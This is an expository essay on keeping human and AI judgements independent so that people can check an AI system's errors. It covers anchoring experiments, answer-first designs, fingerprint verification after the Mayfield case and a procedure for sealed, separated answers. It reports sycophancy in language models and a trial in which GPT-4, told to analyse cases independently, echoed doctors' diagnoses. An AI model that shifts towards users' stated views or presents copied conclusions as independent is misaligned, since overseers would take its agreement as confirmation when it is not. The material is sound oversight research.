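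Training does not seem to stop an AI's errors from affecting people's judgement. NEJM Clinician reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions did not, even though using ChatGPT was optional.

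Some evidence suggests that the effect is smaller in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some physicians had a chatbot's help in preparing for consultations. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing their clinical notes from those of physicians without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could easily miss a few cases where a physician adopted a serious mistake from the chatbot.

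### Does more time help?

An early experiment suggested that it does. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, began with a mathematical model of how a person combines the evidence, the AI's answer and their prior beliefs:

final odds = (odds from evidence)^α × (odds from AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A rational person has all three exponents equal to 1, and an anchored person has a β above 1. Suppose an analyst first thinks an attack and an exercise are equally likely. The images favour an attack by 6 to 1, but the AI's answer favours an exercise by 4 to 1. A rational analyst concludes that an attack is more likely, by 6 to 4. With a β of 1.5, the analyst treats the AI's 4 to 1 as 8 to 1 and concludes that an exercise is more likely, by 8 to 6. The model assumes that the AI's answer is separate evidence. If the AI has seen only the same images, even a β of 1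 may be too high, because the analyst would be counting the images twice.

The researchers then had 47 online participants predict whether students would pass a course, with the AI's prediction on screen. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but reversed eight of its correct predictions. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per student and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. They disagreed with the AI's other predictions about 10% of the time with either time limit. The extra time therefore helped them reject the reversed predictions without making them reject the others more often.

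In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more time on the AI's low-confidence predictions. This helped people reject the wrong ones, but overall accuracy stayed roughly the same. More time is not enough on harder questions, since 20 minutes of research per question did not help the freelancers improve on GPT-4's answers.

### What the anchoring theorem proves

In the model by Donahue and colleagues, a fully anchored person always makes an algorithm's choices less accurate. Suppose an algorithm ranks the right answer first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time, and shows a person its top two options. The person treats the ranking as the truth and chooses the second option only by accident, 10% of the time. Together they are right 65% of the time (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20%), compared with 70% for the algorithm alone. The person's accidental choices lose 7 percentage points when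 the top option is right and gain only 2 when the second option is right.

The theorem covers any number of options and any shortlist that leaves at least one out, apart from a shortlist of one, where the person has no choice to make. It uses the Mallows model, in which rankings become less likely as they put more pairs of options in the wrong order:

probability of a ranking ∝ e^(−φ × number of pairs in the wrong order)

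A higher φ means a more accurate ranker. The algorithm's rankings cluster around the true order, while a fully anchored person's rankings cluster around the order the algorithm produced, without drawing on the person's own knowledge.

The proof pairs each case where the person corrects the algorithm's wrong choice with one where the person replaces its right choice with a wrong one. Swapping the best option with the algorithm's top-ranked option, in both the person's and the algorithm's rankings, turns the first case into the second. The person's ranking remains exactly as likely, because it still differs from the algorithm's in the same way. But the algorithm's ranking becomes more likely, because it is now closer to the true order. Harmful changes are therefore always more common than corrections.

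This result depends on an extreme assumption, since real reviewers usually know something about the question. To model partial anchoring, Donahue and colleagues weight the algorithm's order by *w* and the true order by 1 − *w* when they count wrongly ordered pairs. In their simulations, as *w* increased, the shortlist had to be shorter for the person and the algorithm together to outperform either alone. With strong anchoring, it may be best to show the person just one option, which means letting the algorithm decide.

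### Answering before seeing the AI

If seeing the AI's answer too early causes the trouble, an obvious remedy is to make people answer first. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds with 199 people. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice with an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

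Later work has found limits to cognitive forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that it also made people rely less on correct advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which none of three forcing designs reduced the AI's influence.

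In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested the answer-first design on experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and the other eight saw them only after recording their own answers, which they could then change.

| | AI shown immediately | Provisional answer first |
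|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*On findings about which radiologists seldom disagree.

Answering first made the radiologists better at resisting wrong advice but worse at accepting correct advice. The differences are small and uncertain with so few participants, but answering first could do more harm than good because the AI was usually right. If the AI is right on 94% of findings, as it was overall, the accuracy figures in the table imply that answering first would prevent about 2 errors per 1,000 findings and add about 19.

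The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which is about 5% of the answers that had conflicted with the AI's. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported something it had not flagged, they asked for a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. Answering first preserved most of the disagreements, but it seems to have made the radiologists less inclined to investigate them.

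Other experiments also suggest that people are reluctant to abandon an answer they have given. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after accounting for whether the person and the AI were right. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews had the most influence when people saw them before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion at all.

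### Keeping the first answer

If an organisation asks people to answer first and then lets them revise, but keeps only the final answers, it can lose track of the AI's errors, because a disagreement disappears from the record whenever someone switches to the AI's answer. In the 38 cases where pathology experts abandoned a correct answer at the 25% threshold, the final record would show the expert and the AI in agreement. Comparing the AI's answers with the experts' first estimates would reveal all 38 errors. Under full separation, the first answer is therefore the one used to check the AI. People can still revise their answers to reach a decision, but the organisation must keep the first answers as well.

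Once people have seen an AI's answer, they cannot reconstruct the answer they would have given without it. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) point out that a clinician who has found signs of cancer with an AI's help cannot forget them and judge the scan afresh. Hindsight also distorts memory, so after an AI makes an error, experts may be sure they would not have made it, even when they would have.

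An invented example in the same paper shows how much can be learned from clinicians' first answers, given without the AI. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. Clinicians would find 145 of these cancers alone and 160 with the AI's help. The net gain of 15 comes from 25 cancers that they would find only with the AI, minus 10 that the AI would cause them to miss. A hospital needs the first answers to identify those 10 patients, whose scans would show the AI's developers where it misleads people.

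Lehner and Yeo also simulated an arrangement in which clinicians judge every case first and consult the AI only when they are unsure. It did well in their simulations because the AI had little chance to change correct judgements that clinicians were confident in. But it would be a poor way to monitor the AI, since nobody would see its answers on the cases where clinicians were confident. To find its errors there, the hospital would have to run the AI on every case, without showing it the clinicians' first judgements, and then compare the two. The judgements would have to be withheld because some AI systems shift towards an answer that a person has already given.

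Recording an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't have to take much longer than ordinary review. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists spent an average of about 190 seconds per image with or without this step.

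## Other ways the two judgements lose their independence

Contamination is any route by which one side's judgement influences the other's before both are on record. It can run from the AI to the person or from the person to the AI. A clinical trial has measured the second, less familiar direction.

### Doctors and GPT-4

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested two ways for doctors to work with a customised version of GPT-4. This OpenAI model was no longer new when the trial began in December 2024. Seventy US doctors each had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

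The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to two groups. In one, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, using ordinary sources such as Google and medical databases, and then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system. The system was supposed to analyse the case independently and then write a synthesis, which listed the diagnoses, showed which side had proposed each one, and criticised them. The doctors could discuss the case with the system before keeping or revising their answers.

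Physicians who did not know where each answer came from scored them all:

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI (the second group's first answers) | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than doctors did without it. The differences between the last three rows could be chance.

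The AI's analysis in the second group was not independent. The AI was told to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers, but the person running the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that it was not doing so. The researchers then examined 29 cases from each group. When the AI had the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the researchers compared the same doctors' diagnoses with lists the AI had written without seeing any doctor's answers, the lists included all three in only 3% of cases. The corresponding figures for next steps were 52% and 24%.

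The sample is small and covers only two of the six patients, but the difference between 48% and 3%, or about 14 cases and one, is hard to explain by chance. The researchers did not measure whether the copying made the AI's lists less accurate, and some of the diagnoses it repeated were presumably right.

Once an AI has seen a doctor's diagnoses, its agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. A doctor who finds all three diagnoses on the AI's list may think the AI has independently confirmed them, when it has only repeated them. The AI listed five diagnoses per case, so if it repeated the doctor's three, it could add at most two new ones. The trial also suggests that telling an AI system to ignore an answer is a poor substitute for withholding it.

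### Models that agree with the user

Other language models also yield to people's opinions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of seven model families in which users stated a wrong belief with a simple phrase such as "I believe the answer is X". The models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

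A model might agree with a wrong opinion because it does not know the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) controls for this by using only questions that a model answered correctly twice, the second time with the options swapped. Wrong opinions still changed some of these answers. In all three models tested, repeating the opinion or adding a description to it changed more answers than stating it once. A team that argues its case at length in a shared file may therefore influence an AI system more than a team that leaves a one-line note.

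Newer models have not clearly improved. According to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model tested agreed with participants on average, and there has been no significant trend in either direction since 2024.

Counting changed answers can also understate the influence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model changes its answer only if the suggestion outweighs the model's confidence in that answer. Suppose one AI system gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an exercise, another gives 20 to 1, and both read a note in which a team argues that it is an attack. If the note shifts the odds towards an attack by a factor of six, the first system switches to "attack". The second still answers "exercise", but its confidence falls from 95% to 77%. An organisation that looked only at the answers would think that the note had not affected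 the second system. If the organisation used confidence to decide which answers to check, the note would also have affected that choice.

### Causes that reach both sides

Two sides that never communicate can still make the same mistake if the same thing, such as a shared document, misleads them both. Requiring both sides to work from the same file makes their answers comparable, but it also exposes both to any false entry in it. If a calendar of past army exercises lists one that never took place, the team and the AI system may both conclude that the vehicles near the border are there for a routine exercise.

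Sharing search results doesn't necessarily do much harm, as Jain and colleagues found with their fact-checkers, but the order of the results can matter. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers shuffled a computer's list of possible fingerprint matches before giving it to examiners. The examiners spent more time on the top print and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one.

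The wording of a question can push the team and the AI system towards the same answer. "Are these vehicles here for the usual autumn exercise?" suggests an answer, and language models often go along with a user's apparent view. People respond to hints too. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 online participants to compare a photo of a robber with photos of three other people. They randomly described one as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having served in the military. Participants most often picked the person said to have committed similar crimes. A leading question could therefore produce agreement between a team and an AI system that had no contact.

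Human labels can also make the two judgements less independent, though less visibly. Developers often train an AI system on cases that people have already judged. If the radiologists who labelled the training scans tended to miss a faint sign of cancer, the system may learn to miss it too, and so may a human team with the same medical training. If the hospital then scores the system against similar labels, it will count this error as a correct answer. Shared labels may explain part of the correlation that Shi and colleagues found between people's errors and AI models' errors. But questions that are hard for everyone would also produce a correlation, and we can't separate the two causes from the correlation alone.

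Finally, the two judgements can lose their independence if a team member privately asks an AI. Suppose three analysts answer yes/no questions by majority vote, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others and of the AI system they are checking. The team will catch about 90% of the system's errors. If one analyst secretly copies the system's answers, the team will catch an error only when both of the others are right, which happens 64% of the time. If two copy, the team will catch nothing.

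Finding people who don't use AI is also getting harder. Only 8% of the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in a similar trial a year earlier. These doctors had volunteered for a study of AI, so they may have used it more than most. The figures cover past use in general, not secret use during a task, but they suggest that organisations can no longer assume people work unaided by default. Xu and colleagues allowed their "unaided" raters to consult AI tools.

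### The Mayfield fingerprint

Fingerprint examiners face several of the same problems, because they work with computer searches and check each other's conclusions. Their best-known failure followed the Madrid train bombings of 11 March 2004, which killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for help identifying it. An FBI computer searched millions of stored prints and listed 20 candidates. An examiner decided that the fourth-ranked candidate, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. A second examiner, who knew this conclusion, verified it, and a unit chief agreed.

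On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police had compared the prints themselves and got a negative result. Two days later, without having asked why, FBI examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and an expert appointed by the court confirmed the match on 19 May. But by then the Spanish police had traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, and the FBI withdrew its identification four days later.

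In *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, the US Justice Department's internal watchdog traced the mistake first to an unusual resemblance between Mayfield's and Daoud's prints. Ten of the features that examiners used to match the print to Mayfield also matched Daoud. The computer search had made such a coincidence more likely, because searching a huge database finds the wrong people whose prints are most likely to fool an examiner. One fingerprint expert who had spent 14 years on a board investigating mistaken identifications recalled 25 to 30 of them, and all but one had started with a computer search.

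The first examiner then used circular reasoning. After seeing Mayfield's print, the examiner marked five features on the blurred print from Madrid that turned out not to exist on Daoud's finger. There was no evidence that the examiner had noticed these features earlier.

Reviewers disagreed about whether knowing the first examiner's conclusion led the verifier to make the same mistake. Several members of an international panel of experts thought it had tainted the check, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that. The verifier had left no notes and declined an interview, and colleagues said the verifier would not simply defer to another examiner. The inspectors also gave weight to the court's expert having made the same error under no pressure from FBI colleagues. However, the court had appointed this expert to review the FBI's identification, so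 the expert also knew the FBI's answer in advance.

The unit chief admitted that respect for the two examiners had biased the final review. The chief also said that no dispute between an examiner and a verifier had needed settling in about three years, over thousands of identifications. This may be because the first examiners were very careful or because the verifiers caught very few errors.

### Blind verification and sequential unmasking

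After the Mayfield case, the FBI changed its procedures to include blind verification, in which a second examiner works without knowing what the first one concluded. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), a supervisor picks the second examiner from a different team, to reduce the chance that they have overheard discussion of the case. The second examiner gets an unmarked photograph and no images from the computer search.

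A request for verification can reveal the first examiner's conclusion even when the laboratory hides it. If the laboratory sent out only matches for blind verification, the verifier would know that the first examiner had found a match. It therefore also sends some prints for which the first examiner ruled out a match or could not decide. Examiners told the inspectors that they could not guess the first conclusion. The laboratory reserves blind verification for riskier situations, such as cases that depend on a single identified print. Other identifications still go to a verifier who knows the result.

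Sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner sees information. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter to a scientific journal, proposed it for DNA evidence. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner may revise the first analysis but must document any change. The FBI adopted a similar rule for fingerprints. If examiners notice a new feature during the comparison, they mark it on a second photograph, so the original analysis stays intact. In the Mayfield case, this rule would have made it obvious that the five imaginary features had been added late.

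*Biased and Biasing* recommends ordering the rest of the evidence too, so that a detective watches video recordings before reading eyewitness statements. An intelligence team could similarly describe everything in the satellite images, including the tents, before reading the calendar of past exercises.

Tests support using a second examiner but do not show whether that examiner needs to be blind. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a test in which 156 examiners, working separately, compared prints with candidates from an FBI computer search. Examiners wrongly declared a match 0.2% of the time when the prints came from different people, and no two examiners made the same false match. They wrongly ruled out a match 4.2% of the time when the prints came from the same person, and other examiners repeated 15% of these errors. A separate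 second opinion would have caught every false match in the test but missed some of the false exclusions. One participant made most of the false matches, so a second opinion might not catch every false match in another group.

Verifiers who are not blind can also do well. *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?*, a transcript of a talk, describes a test in which verifiers knew whose print the first examiner had named but still rejected every false match. The transcript is weak evidence by itself, and examiners may be more careful in a test than in everyday work. But *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), from the US forensic standards organisation OSAC, calls blind verification costly and says it is unclear whether it gives more accurate results than open verification, because nobody has published a complete, well-designed comparison.

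There is better evidence that outside information can change an examiner's judgement. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. According to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, examiners also tended to abandon their own previous match when they were led to think that an earlier match was a mistake. So a team that hears how badly the AI system misread the same valley last year may lean against the answer they expect it to give this year, even if they haven't seen that answer.

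A hint can change how people rate the evidence without changing their final decision. In another part of Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, each of three faces came with a random "confidence score" supposedly calculated by a computer. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the robber's, at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.20 for the face with the lowest score. But they were about equally likely to identify each face as the robber's.

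### A separation procedure

An organisation that wants separate answers from a human team and an AI system can combine five measures. None of them covers every threat.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question writer | Hints in the wording that push both sides the same way | Assumptions that the writer shares with everyone else |
| Log of shared sources | Mistaking two answers based on one document for independent support | Errors in the documents themselves |
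| Control of AI access | Team members copying an AI, and the AI system reading the team's notes | Errors learned from human labels, and beliefs people have already picked up from AI |
| Sealed, time-stamped answers | Either side changing its answer after seeing the other's | Any influence before the answers are sealed |
| Planted test cases | Large leaks going unnoticed | Small leaks, and shared errors that the test cases do not cover |

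The question writer should have no stake in the answer and should not know which answer the team or the AI system is leaning towards. The writer lists the possible answers in random order, then asks a colleague to guess which one the organisation expects. If the colleague can tell, the wording needs more work. The writer should also not mention how the AI did on similar questions.

Each side logs every document it relies on and how it found each one. If the team and the AI system both answer "exercise" and both cite the same calendar, the organisation knows to check the calendar before treating their agreement as reassuring. If each side ran its own searches, their sources would overlap less, but they would no longer have equal evidence.

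To control access, the organisation starts the AI system in a new session that contains only the question and the agreed file, with no memory of earlier conversations and no access to the team's folders. The team works on computers without AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. A ban is hard to enforce on people's own phones, so members should also declare any AI use when they submit their answers. The organisation should not punish members for AI use they declare, because discarding a contaminated answer is better than unknowingly keeping it.

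Each side sends its written answers to a person or program that releases nothing until both sets have arrived. Later corrections go in a separate record, like the FBI's second photograph.

Planted cases can test whether the AI's answers are leaking to the team. Suppose the organisation prepares 40 yes/no questions and tosses a coin for each to decide which answer to file as the AI's. It stores these fake answers where the team could see them only by breaking the rules, and keeps them away from anyone who might act on them. If the team is working separately, its answers will match the fake ones about 20 times, however accurate it is. Without a leak, 28 or more matches would happen less than 1% of the time. The test could easily miss a small leak, since a team that copied one answer in ten would average only 22 matches. It also wouldn't catch an analyst who privately asked a different chatbot.

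To test for influence in the other direction, the organisation can run the AI system on the same cases with and without the team's notes, much as Everett and colleagues compared the two sets of lists. It can also plant old cases with known outcomes and count how often the team and the AI system are both wrong, which reveals shared errors whatever their cause. The FBI laboratory considered planting decoy fingerprints in its blind verifications, but its staff found realistic ones difficult and slow to create.

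## Finding out why the judgements differ

Once both sides have sealed their answers, an organisation can compare them and investigate the differences. Some will be caused by AI errors. Others arise because the two sides saw different evidence, understood the question differently or disagreed about how much risk to accept. An organisation that counts every difference as an AI error will ask its developers to fix faults that don't exist.

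### Making the answers comparable

Labels such as "exercise" and "attack" are the easiest answers to compare because they either match or don't, but they don't show how sure each side is. If one side puts the chance of an attack at 49% and the other at 51%, their labels differ even though they agree almost completely. Labels can also match when the two sides see the evidence very differently, as when one puts the chance at 55% and the other at 95%.

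Probabilities avoid this problem. Suppose an AI system gives a ceasefire a 20% chance of lasting a year and a human team gives it 70%. The gap is 50 percentage points. Converting the figures to odds shows how differently the two sides weigh the evidence:

(70 ÷ 30) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) ≈ 9.3

The team's odds are about nine times the AI's, so the investigator is looking for something that could change the odds by that factor. By this measure, a disagreement between 1% and 10% is slightly larger (a factor of 11), though the two figures are only nine percentage points apart.

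Neither measure shows whether the dispute would affect a decision. If a government would send observers whenever the ceasefire had less than an 80% chance of lasting, it would send them whichever side's figure it used. With figures of 75% and 85%, the gap would be much smaller, but the decision would depend on which figure the government used.

To compare long written assessments, someone who doesn't know which one came from the AI can first break each into claims that could be true or false on their own. Two reports on the border might both state that the army has trained in the valley before but contradict each other about the tents, and only the team's report might mention fuel deliveries. The AI may have overlooked the fuel, so the omission is worth checking. Comparing the claims can also reveal that two reports reach the same conclusion for incompatible reasons.

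### Five causes of disagreement

| Cause | In the border example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | The team has an informant's report that the AI system never received | Give each side what it lacked and ask both to answer again |
| Different reading of the question | The AI system counts a brief raid as an attack, and the team counts only an invasion | Reword the question and ask again |
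| Different assumptions | The AI system assumes the army will do what it did last autumn | Write the assumption down and look for evidence that would test it |
| Different values | Both put the chance of an attack at 30%, but only the team thinks that justifies a warning | Refer the choice to whoever is responsible for the decision |
| Plain error | The AI system has classed a field hospital as stores | Correct it and add it to the record of AI errors |

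It makes sense to check first whether both sides read the question the same way, because this takes little effort and the rest of the dispute means little if they didn't. Some of the disputes over mathematical proofs described earlier came from different readings of the grading standard.

A dispute can have several causes. To separate them, an organisation can run the AI system again in a fresh session with one thing changed. If the system switches to "attack" after receiving the informant's report, the missing evidence probably explains the dispute. The organisation should repeat both versions several times, because the system's answers can vary from run to run. This test works less well on people, since they remember their first answer. The system's own explanation is weaker evidence than a rerun, because it may leave out what produced the answer.

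How often the two sides disagree also depends on how much interpretation the question requires. Medical researchers see this when they appraise published studies with a checklist, which suits separate judgement because they can compare the two sets of answers item by item. *Strong on the objective, divergent on the subjective* (2026) compared AI and human appraisals of randomised trials and found strong overall agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). As the title indicates, the differences were mainly on the subjective items.

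*Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (2024) combined one person's ratings with a language model's and set aside the items on which the two differed, which would go to a second person. With a checklist for how completely a review reports its methods and results, the two differed on 25% to 35% of the items, and 89% to 96% of their shared answers matched the human consensus. With a tool for judging how closely a trial resembles everyday medical practice, they differed on more than 70%, and 80% to 86% of their shared answers matched. That tool uses a five-point scale, so there were more ways to differ. But when a person and a model disagree on most items, the wording of the criteria is a more likely cause than many separate AI errors.

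### Why the largest gap may not be the best place to start

With hundreds of disagreements and few investigators, an organisation might start with the largest gaps. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, give a reason to be careful. They studied a related choice: when an AI has already scored several aspects of a case, which aspects should a person judge as well? Under a linear model, the value of asking about an aspect is:

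value = relevance² × unexplained variance

The unexplained variance is the variance in people's scores that the AI's scores don't predict. Relevance is how much the final outcome changes with each point of the unexplained part of people's scores.

Suppose an AI scores every scientific paper three points higher for clarity than people do. Anyone who knows this can subtract three, so asking a person adds nothing. Now suppose the AI gives every paper 6 for originality, while people give half of them 4 and half 8. This gap is only two points, but nobody can tell from the AI's score which papers people would rate highly. People's scores have a variance of 4 that the AI's score doesn't explain. If each point changes the overall verdict by half a point, the value of asking a person is 0.5² × 4 = 1.

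Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Language models scored ten aspects of each paper, and the researchers tried to predict the average score its reviewers gave. The models rated papers far too favourably. When asked for a decision, GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. Its overall scores differed from the reviewers' average by about 1.87 points on a ten-point scale. A statistical model that used GPT-5-mini's aspect scores and corrected for its biases reduced the error to about 0.70. Adding human judgements on three well-chosen aspects reduced it to 0.475, about the same as using human judgements on all ten without the AI (0.481).

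The researchers also tried asking people about the aspects with the largest predicted gap between human and AI scores. With two aspects per paper, this rule's error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the better rule's. That is a substantial increase, since the whole difference between GPT-5-mini's corrected scores and full human judgement was about 0.22 points.

In practice, the better rule was simpler than its formula suggests. When it could select three aspects, it selected the strength of the claims and evidence, originality, and significance for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have done as well. The results are probably too optimistic, because another AI extracted the "human" aspect scores from the same written reviews whose overall scores the researchers were predicting.

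A more basic difficulty in applying the rule to AI oversight is that Tan and colleagues wanted to predict reviewers' verdicts, so they could simply correct a constant bias. An organisation looking for AI errors should care about that bias, since a system that would accept nearly every bad paper has a serious fault. It should investigate a few of the gaps the bias produces, tell the developers, and then stop investigating repeats. After that, it should give more attention to gaps that depart from the usual pattern. If the AI's estimates are normally 30 points below the team's, an estimate 20 points above the team's is more interesting than another one 30 points below.

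The rule can also miss important subjects that rarely come up. It never selected ethics because at most 3.8% of the reviews discussed it, so the human scores hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such subjects, even when the rule does not select them.

### The border dispute, row by row

Structured analytic techniques can help investigators find the exact point on which two sides differ. In a key assumptions check, each side lists what has to be true for its answer to hold, and what evidence would show that it isn't. The AI system's list might include these assumptions:

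- The army is repeating its usual autumn routine.
- The tents hold stores.
- The radio traffic is genuine.

The team's list might contain the last of these and two of its own: that the tents are a field hospital, and that this army doesn't take field hospitals on exercises. The lists show where to look for the cause of the dispute. They also show that both sides trust the radio traffic, which a comparison of answers would miss. If the army is faking that traffic, both sides are wrong about it.

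Richards Heuer set out the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) to stop analysts from favouring evidence that fits what they already believe. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) explain in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that the analyst puts the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative ratings and judges the hypothesis with the least evidence against it to be the most likely.

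Here is how the two sides might separately fill in the table for the border:

| Evidence | Exercise: AI | Exercise: team | Attack: AI | Attack: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of vehicles near the border | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exercises in the same valley three autumns running | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine radio traffic | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Row of tents | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

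The AI system has less evidence against an exercise (0 compared with −1), and the team has less against an attack (−1 compared with −2). They agree on three of the four rows and disagree on the tents. An army would mass vehicles for either an exercise or an attack, so the vehicles row doesn't help decide between them and the analyst can remove it.

The investigator can check this diagnosis against the recorded probabilities. The AI system gave an attack a 20% chance and the team gave it 65%, so the team's odds are about 7.4 times the AI's. If the two sides agree about everything except the tents, the tents must account for the whole difference. That would be reasonable if this army were about seven times as likely to set up a field hospital before an attack as during an exercise. A sharper image can show whether the tents are a hospital, and images of the three earlier exercises can show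 whether the army had one then. If the tents are a hospital and the army also had one during those exercises, the AI system misread the tents but the team gave them too much weight.

The table also shows a weakness in ACH. The AI system's main argument was that the army had trained in the valley three autumns running. This supports the exercise hypothesis but isn't inconsistent with an attack, so it doesn't change the totals. Mandel and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which four pieces of evidence strongly support a hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it. Under the ACH rule, that hypothesis ranks below one with almost no support and one mild contradiction.

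They suspect the rule comes from a misapplied idea in the philosophy of science. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. But one piece of evidence can rarely disprove a claim about a particular event, such as that a country is building a nuclear weapon, so analysts need to weigh the supporting evidence as well.

### Do the techniques improve judgement?

The most careful test of ACH involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, received half a day of training in ACH and then had to use it. The others used whatever method they liked. All the analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 of the man's features (such as his age and the languages he spoke), and the percentage of each tribe that had each feature. The correct answer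 was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, report how the analysts worked:

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how informative each clue was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16* |
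| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

*Only 16 analysts showed enough working to tell.

ACH encouraged analysts to think about the value of each clue, but it didn't help them find the right tribe. Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave afterwards, and found that the group without ACH was slightly more accurate. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the basic rules of probability, such as adding up to 100%, and averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. A human team that checks an AI system could do the same with its members' separate estimates before comparing the result with the AI's.

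The experiment may understate the difference ACH could make. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed its central rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence, and 16 of the untrained analysts drew a matrix anyway. The task also supplied every hypothesis, so the experiment couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of hypotheses they would otherwise miss. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is plausible for weighing evidence, but less so for thinking of hypotheses, which the task didn't require.

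Other tests of ACH have also been discouraging. Martha Whitesmith ran an experiment in 2016 with a disguised version of the intelligence on Saddam Hussein's biological and nuclear weapons. In it, ACH didn't reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for an existing belief, or stop the order of the information from affecting people's judgements. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a criminal case. Those trained in ACH were no more likely than the others to look for evidence that might clear the suspect, and only about a third of them said they had used the matrix.

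Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lehner and colleagues that did find a benefit. Among its 24 participants, ACH reduced confirmation bias in people without experience of analysis, but not in those with experience, who had shown less bias to begin with.

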